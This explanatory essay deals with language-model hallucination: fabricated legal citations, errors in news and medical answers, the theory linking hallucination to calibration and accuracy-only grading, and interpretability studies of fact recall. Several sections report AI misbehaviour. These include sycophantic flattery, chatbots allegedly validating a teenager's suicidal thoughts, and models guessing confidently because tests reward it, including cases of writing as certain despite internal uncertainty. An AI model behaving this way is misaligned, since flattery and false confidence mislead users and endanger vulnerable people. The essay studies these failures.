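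Most of the people involved aren't lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. But the number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 361 in 2026 by early October, long after *Mata* made the danger famous. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a clerk caught false quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000.

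None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The count is also too low, because, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out, courts don't spot every fabrication or mention every one they spot, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

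Measuring how often these systems hallucinate requires testing them directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that look up documents before answering. So a system with access to real cases can still misstate the law.

### References in reports and papers

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The government paid about A$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written. It also cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte published a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm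 had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund part of the fee. The government department said the recommendations still stood, which may be true, but readers could no longer tell from the references which claims had support.

Experts miss these errors too. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted after peer review. Those papers are a small share of the several thousand the conference accepted, and a false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong.

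People also misuse references without AI. A 2025 review by Baethge and Jergas of studies of medical journals found that about 17% of the statements that papers attributed to their sources were inaccurate, and that about half of these errors were serious. Language models make the same mistake, and some of the precedents cited in *Varghese* were real cases unrelated to the point at issue. But models also readily produce complete references to works that don't exist, which people seldom do by accident.

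### A refund that the airline didn't offer

The best-known ruling about a chatbot's false promise may not involve a language model. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. A chatbot there told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The same message linked to the airline's policy, under which the fare could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630 for two flights, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

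In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this a "remarkable submission", since the chatbot was only a part of the website, and found that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

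Air Canada never explained what kind of program the chatbot was. Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released, and a simple program with stock replies could have given the same answer, so the case is no evidence either way about whether language models understand what they write. It does bear on the complaint that nobody is answerable for what a model writes, because Air Canada was held responsible for what the chatbot on its website wrote.

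### Errors in news answers

In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of four AI assistants. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, as the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.)

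The 45% figure includes problems other than false statements. The most common problem was sourcing, which includes giving no source or citing one that doesn't support the claim. It affected 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Much of the total came from one product.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
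| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Apart from sourcing, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The death toll kept changing, so a correct answer depended more on having current information than on understanding the question. A clearer sign of poor understanding came when Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini relied on a comedy segment as though it were news reporting, apparently failing to recognise a joke, which is part of understanding language.

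The study did not compare the assistants with humans, for example by giving well-read people the same questions, ten minutes and a search engine. Its raters also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for audiences. The BBC compared its own results over time, and the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37%. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, although the products tested were by then a year old.

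NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. Journalists worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to write 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Every chatbot rejected the premise. Across all the questions, chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time, and they exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the search engines.

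These questions tested whether chatbots would go along with the user as well as what they knew, because a chatbot could easily have accepted the user's assumption and explained why Ukraine had done it. The results show that chatbots don't always defer to the person asking. Whether being wrong a quarter of the time is poor depends on how accurate the reader's other ways of finding the answer would have been.

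### Medical advice

In 2025 three doctors, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, published the case of a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Wanting to cut chloride out of his diet, he had consulted ChatGPT and then replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. The man recovered after about three weeks in hospital.

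The doctors never saw his conversation, so nobody knows what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. If the man received a similar answer, it may have been chemically correct but dangerous as dietary advice. A doctor or chemist would probably have asked what the substitute was for. In Bender and Koller's terms, ChatGPT would have failed to recover the intent behind the words.

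In a randomised experiment published in 2026, Bean and colleagues tested whether language models help ordinary people make medical decisions. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

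| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group. The models evidently contained much of the medical knowledge, but participants didn't benefit from it in conversation. They left out important symptoms and didn't always take up a correct suggestion from the model. In one pair of conversations, two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

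Not all of this is the models' fault, since a patient who leaves out a symptom can mislead a doctor too. But doctors know that patients leave things out, so they ask questions. The experiment therefore measured an ability that medical exams don't, which is finding out what someone else's situation is. It used models from 2024, so the percentages are probably out of date. Any test that supplies the full description will still miss the gap between what a system can answer and what a person gets from it.

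### Flattery and people in distress

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model excessively flattering, which researchers usually call sycophancy. In a guide for developers that accompanied their study, the EBU and BBC also list flattery among the errors in news answers.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models' replies to people seeking advice with replies written by humans. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In further experiments, participants who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering replies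 as better.

Flattery is most dangerous when the user is ill or desperate. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, alleging that her son's relationship with one of them contributed to his death. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help.

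A complaint gives only one side, and it is very hard to establish what caused a suicide. Even if the allegations are true, they don't show whether the models understood what they were reading. A model that failed to recognise a crisis would lack an important kind of understanding, while the fault in one that recognised it and kept agreeing would be closer to bad character or bad training than to ignorance. The transcript might look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require examining the model's activations or testing separately whether it can recognise danger.

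### Why readers miss the errors

Most of the people in these cases could have checked. Schwartz searched for *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that legal citations are easy to imitate because they all follow the same format, and that no lawyer knows every past case. Readers of news rarely check either. In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey, reported in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026), 44% of people who used chatbots for news said they trusted it. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines.

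*New sources of inaccuracy* suggests that an authoritative style invites trust or shallow reading. Bender and colleagues had similarly warned in 2021 that people find meaning in any fluent text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues had participants read a model's answers to factual questions, with explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants generally thought the model was more accurate than it was. When the researchers made the explanations longer, participants became more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

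People are easily swayed by confident humans as well, but the length and detail of a person's writing are often evidence of knowledge. Someone who can write three pages on bankruptcy law has usually studied it, whereas a language model can quickly write three pages about anything. Readers who judge a model by length and detail will overrate it most on subjects about which it stores the fewest facts.

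Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy. The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers give some indication of how likely it is to be right, but its standard explanations hardly reflected these probabilities. When the researchers reworded the explanations to sound unsure where the probability was low, participants estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and they got better at telling which answers to believe.

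## Why do models state falsehoods so fluently?

A language model can write as smoothly about something it has no information on as about anything else, because training text contains far more evidence about wording than about most facts. For example, phrases such as "was born on", followed by a date, occur millions of times, while a particular person's birthday may occur once or never.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were in the requested format, but all were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

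Pretraining explains why a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. After "Adam Kalai was born on", the next tokens are nearly always a date. If the model can't tell which date is right, it does best by giving each one a probability of about 1/365, for a training penalty of about 5.9. It would do much worse by putting nearly all its probability on "I don't know", because text hardly ever continues that way. When the model generates text, one of the dates is picked, and the finished sentence looks just like one about a birthday that appeared many times in training.

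### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem, and published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI. The theorem applies to base models and assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the hallucinations it predicts can't come from copying other people's mistakes.

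Sort all plausible statements into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Now imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. The test-taker has to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test if we count it as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

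$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test items it gets wrong. The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as valid and how often those statements occur in real text.

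The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a model can make on the test, which are accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$ and will sometimes write it. The same error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. If the model rejects valid statements, it has given them low probability. A well-calibrated model must give its low-probability statements as much total probability as they have in real text, and most of those statements are errors.

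For 100 people whose birthdays a model has no information about, there are 100 valid birthday statements and 36,400 errors. If the model gives all 36,500 the same probability, each falls just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all and gets half the test wrong. With $\delta$ at zero, the theorem implies that at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.73%, of the birthdays it writes will be wrong. The true error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

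The link to classification is more useful than the obvious point that a model without information will be wrong, because researchers already know a lot about what makes classification hard. "Greetings" and "Greatings" are easy to tell apart after enough examples, so base models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so examples of other people's birthdays don't help a model with a new person's. Other errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, probably because it reads tokens rather than letters.

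A model can avoid the bound by being badly calibrated. One that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but it fails at predicting text, which is the goal of pretraining. Because such a model is possible, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable. Later training can make a model abstain, or say that it doesn't know.

### Facts that occur once

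The number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a base model will have to guess. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed implies about a 20% chance that the next birthday mentioned would belong to someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. A well-calibrated model writes about such people's birthdays roughly as often as real text does, and nearly always gets the date wrong.

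If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on about 20% of birthdays or more. The number of facts that occur once indicates how many other facts are missing from the text. This doesn't imply that models forget what they saw only once, since an ideal learner could remember all of those facts.

The full bound subtracts some corrections from $s$, the share of training examples whose fact occurs once:

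$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question and $N$ is the number of training examples. For birthdays, with $s$ at 20% and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, but a billion guarantee 19%. By contrast, country capitals occur again and again, so $s$ is close to zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Models do in fact rarely get capitals wrong.

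The theory fits invented references less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear in several places, yet models are notorious for inventing references, and fake citations have turned up in courts and conference papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. They may be right, but then how often a fact occurs can't explain one of the most familiar kinds of hallucination.

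An earlier version of the theory, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), counted a statement as true only if the source of the training text contained it. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even a new and correct theorem. The later papers avoid this by starting from a set of errors, which can simply be the false statements.

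### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to go that far, because most tests give a point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. Under plain scoring a guess earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess earns $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so abstaining is better. In general, when a wrong answer costs $L$ points, guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$:

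| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess only if more than this sure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten widely used tests gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even that one may rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains factual errors.

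They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and scored 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini. It answered another 62% of the questions but gained only about 6 points of accuracy, so it was right on roughly one in eleven of the extra questions, compared with 43% of those it had answered before. GPT-5-mini evidently had some ability to pick out the questions it was likely to get right, and scoring by accuracy alone gave it no credit for using that ability.

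The same grading can discourage developers from adopting a fix. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. They propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. With the rule stated, the fix improved every model's score, whether or not wrong answers carried a penalty.

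This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Human raters who prefer confident answers would also push a model toward guessing, and some types of fine-tuning on new facts can do the same.

### Names the model recognises

Researchers have found part of the mechanism that detects whether a model can recall facts about a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find some features that respond to familiar names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. When they strengthened a feature for familiar names while asking about an invented athlete, the model became more likely to make up an answer.

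Ferrando and colleagues trained the autoencoders on a base model, but the features also affected when its chatbot version refused to answer. Post-training seems to have reused a signal the base model already had. The features also disrupted the attention that normally carries facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Claude answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude answered that he played chess.

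The signal can also go wrong without anyone interfering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he hadn't written. Recognising his name had apparently been enough to suppress the refusal, even though Claude couldn't recall the particular fact. If this is typical, obscure details about famous subjects need the most care, since a model is more likely to hold back when it doesn't recognise the name.

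### Right answers that never come out

Models can also get a question wrong while holding information that would have let them answer it correctly. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Inside-Out* (2025) by having three open models answer each factual question up to 1,000 times. They then compared two ways of ranking right answers above wrong ones, using either the probabilities the model gave to the answers or a probe trained on the model's activations to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

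The probe did about 40% better on average. In some cases a model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts, although the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. For those questions the researchers had to supply the right answer, so the experiment shows something closer to recognition than to recall, as when people can't think of a name but know it when they hear it. Still, a false answer isn't good evidence that the fact is missing from the weights.

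### Recall, a rule of thumb or a guess

A true answer isn't good evidence that the model has stored the fact, either. Denitsa Saynova and colleagues, in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored where Lindgren was born. It may be inferring the country from her Swedish-sounding name, which would work for many people but fail for a Canadian with Swedish grandparents. Or it may have almost nothing to go on, and "Sweden" happened to get the highest probability.

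A model can produce the same completion by recalling a fact, using a rule of thumb or guessing, so Saynova and colleagues sorted examples by other evidence. They checked whether the answer stayed the same when they reworded the prompt, since guesses often change, and whether a surface clue such as the sound of the name could have produced it. In experiments on the models' activations, feed-forward layers in the middle mattered most for recall, while late layers at the last token mattered more for rules of thumb and guesses.

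This is another example of the difference between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, but here the general rule is the less reliable of the two. It also complicates studies of how models store facts, because researchers who choose examples only by whether the model answers correctly will be studying a mixture of recall and luck.

### How often current models do it

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses *AA-Omniscience v1.1* to test them on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

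A high hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that most of a model's answers were false. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a rate of 72.6%, although the model answered 67.2% of the questions correctly and only about 24% incorrectly. A low rate can also mislead. Gemini 4 Argon had a low rate, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was not among the top three, which means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

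The November scores also show how much the ranking depends on what a mistake costs. The shares here follow from the published scores and are approximate:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 68 | 59 |
| Score if errors cost 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score if errors cost 3 | 2 | 45 |

For a pub quiz, Fable 5.1 is the better choice. For drug doses it would be Carbon, if the answers came from memory alone.

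Several Claude models released in 2026 guess more than the ones before them. Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5, but this added about as many right answers as wrong ones, so its net score stayed level. This is some evidence against blaming plain scoring alone, since the net score does penalise errors. But a one-point penalty only discourages guesses less than 50% likely to be right.

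Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. These percentages are comparable with Artificial Analysis's only if the questions and the definition of hallucination are the same.

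Two other studies show how large that problem is. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species names and let them answer "NA". Hallucination rates ranged from 0.5%, for the small model GPT-5-nano, to 92%. On HalluHard, a test with follow-up questions about law, medicine, research and programming, GPT-5-nano had a hallucination rate of 85.1%, the worst in its family, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Recognizing an invented name is evidently a different skill from getting the details right about real things.

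HalluHard also tested the usual remedy, web search. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without it and 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the share of the model's references that failed the check from 38.6% to 7%. But even with search, the sources the model cited didn't support 29.5% of its claims, down from 83.9% without it.

### Is it bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that the term describes chatbots better than "hallucination" does. Hallucinating means misperceiving something, and a model that invents a birthday hasn't misperceived anything. It produces true dates in the same way as false ones, so on their view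 the true ones are bullshit too.

Hicks and colleagues distinguish two types of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. Hard bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, as when a student bluffs through an essay on a book he hasn't read. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft type. Whether it produces the hard type depends on whether it has intentions, which they leave more open.

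The charge of soft bullshit is fair for a base model, since the pretraining penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, but chatbots are a harder case. Sarah Fisher and others have disputed whether all language models must bullshit. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024), Fisher argues that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and that models can do this but need not if they have suitable guardrails.

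The findings from inside models partly support this more limited view. A chatbot that declines to answer because it doesn't recognise a name has a mechanism that makes false answers less likely. Hicks and colleagues could reply that the mechanism tracks familiarity, not truth, and the Karpathy example supports that reply. Their charge fits best when a model has a signal that it is unsure but writes as though it were certain. Anthropic found what it called a surprising number of such cases in Opus 5.

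Whether a person's guess counts as bullshit depends on the setting. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice test isn't bullshitting, because everyone knows that the rules reward guessing. The same guess would be bullshit if she gave it to a patient as medical advice. A model that has learned to answer as if it were always taking an exam does something similar, and the patient has no way of knowing whether the answer is a guess. But if that is the problem, it comes from the way developers train particular models. Models with the same basic design differ enormously in how often they answer without having the relevant facts, so indifference to truth can't simply be inherent in language models.

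## Where are facts stored, and how are they recalled?

Whatever allows a language model to continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" is in its weights, mixed in with everything else it has learned, so a developer can't read it as they could a file of facts. To find it, researchers divide a fact into a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (being in a city) and an object (Paris). They give a model the subject and the relation, then follow the activations from layer to layer until the model outputs the object.

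### One sentence on its way through a model

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied recall in two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model got right. It describes recall as a three-step process.

The first step happens at the last token of the subject, "Tower". Its starting vector is the same for every tower, so attention must bring in "Eiffel" from the token before. Early feed-forward layers then add information associated with the Eiffel Tower, perhaps that it is in Paris, is in France and is made of iron. Tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, so nothing at "Tower" can depend on the later words "is in the city of". The model therefore retrieves many facts about the subject at this step, regardless of which one will complete the sentence.

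To check this, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were distinctive words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced the share of such words by about 88%, while switching off attention layers instead reduced it by less than 30%.

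In the second step, the final token of the prompt, "of", collects information about the relation from the words around it. In the third step, attention uses this information to extract the city from the enriched vector at "Tower". Geva and colleagues tested both steps by preventing the final token from attending to other tokens in a band of layers. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the greatest effect in later layers, as one would expect if information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject.

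For 68% of the facts in GPT-2, the model's final answer was the top candidate in the output of at least one attention layer. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did more than pass on a finished answer. An attention layer consists of many small units, called heads, that work in parallel. In the cases where attention drew out the answer, the researchers found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer 30% of the time in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, so some facts are stored at least partly in the attention layers.

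### Keys and values

Feed-forward layers do most of the enriching, and they contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of these layers works as a memory. It holds many pairs of a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are both lists of weights. The layer compares the incoming vector $x$ with every key, and the better a key matches, the more of its value the layer adds to the output:

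$$\text{output} = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The function $f$ turns negative results into zero, so a key that doesn't match contributes nothing.

Suppose the vector at "Tower" is $(3, 1)$ and the layer has three pairs. The numbers are invented. For simplicity, the table gives each value as its effect on the scores of "Paris", "iron" and "London".

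| Key | Match $x \cdot k_i$ | After $f$ | Value (Paris, iron, London) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (2, 1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 0.5) |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Total | | | | (6, 4, 0.5) |

The layer raises "Paris" most and "iron" almost as much, and leaves the choice between them to later layers.

The 2020 study examined 160 real keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students read the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly and found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, these were mostly patterns of wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers more often responded to a topic, such as television programmes. Most of these text patterns are much less specific than a fact about the Eiffel Tower.

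A layer's "memory" is spread across many keys and values, rather than holding each fact in a separate place. A typical passage activated hundreds of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top candidate for the next token was not the top candidate of any single value.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, distinguish two readings of the formula. In the first, each neuron (one key with its value) is a separate memory. In the second, the key is the whole pattern of matches across the layer, and the value weights together turn that pattern into an output. The second reading allows far more facts than neurons, much as superposition allows more features than dimensions. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) supports the second reading because storing facts in individual neurons makes poor use of a layer's capacity. But if facts are stored as patterns across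 a layer, the weights that help produce "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower also help produce other answers for other subjects.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known method for finding where a model recalls a fact. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

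1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model carry on from there.

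The effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where restoring an activation brings back the right answer. As expected, restoration has a strong effect at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes the answer. Meng and colleagues also found a strong effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Across 1,000 facts in a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation at this token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the output of feed-forward layers at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

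"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the subject's last token. The researchers then changed the weights of one such layer to insert a new fact, and the model produced it, which seemed to confirm their conclusion.

### Does tracing find where a fact is stored?

If it does, then changing the weights at the layer that tracing identifies should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where the usual editing methods make their changes. Yet edits at layer 6 achieved, on average, 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and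 adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

This doesn't show that tracing gives the wrong location. An edit can change the model's output without being made where the fact is stored, just as dye added anywhere between a reservoir and a tap colors the water that comes out. A successful edit is therefore no longer good evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

Tracing can also give different locations for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. Benz and colleagues tried three wordings of the Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2. They traced the answer to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a sentence about the most iconic structure in Paris. They tested only a few hand-picked examples, and most results fell in the same broad region of the model. The method may be able to identify a region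 but not a single layer.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer an explanation based on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They gave each model prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process Merkel's name for the model to answer "German". At the other layers, they substituted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so replacing the activations at a layer that mattered would pull the answer towards "English".

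For most facts, the model needed several layers that weren't next to each other. In the Merkel example, the necessary layers included 4 and 8 but none in between. Most facts also had at least one backup, a different and usually deeper set of layers that could produce the answer. If recall works this way, an edit to any necessary layer can succeed, whether or not the fact is stored there. A layer may be necessary only because it converts the name into a form that a later layer can use. So even this method finds where a model processes a fact, which may not be where it stores the fact.

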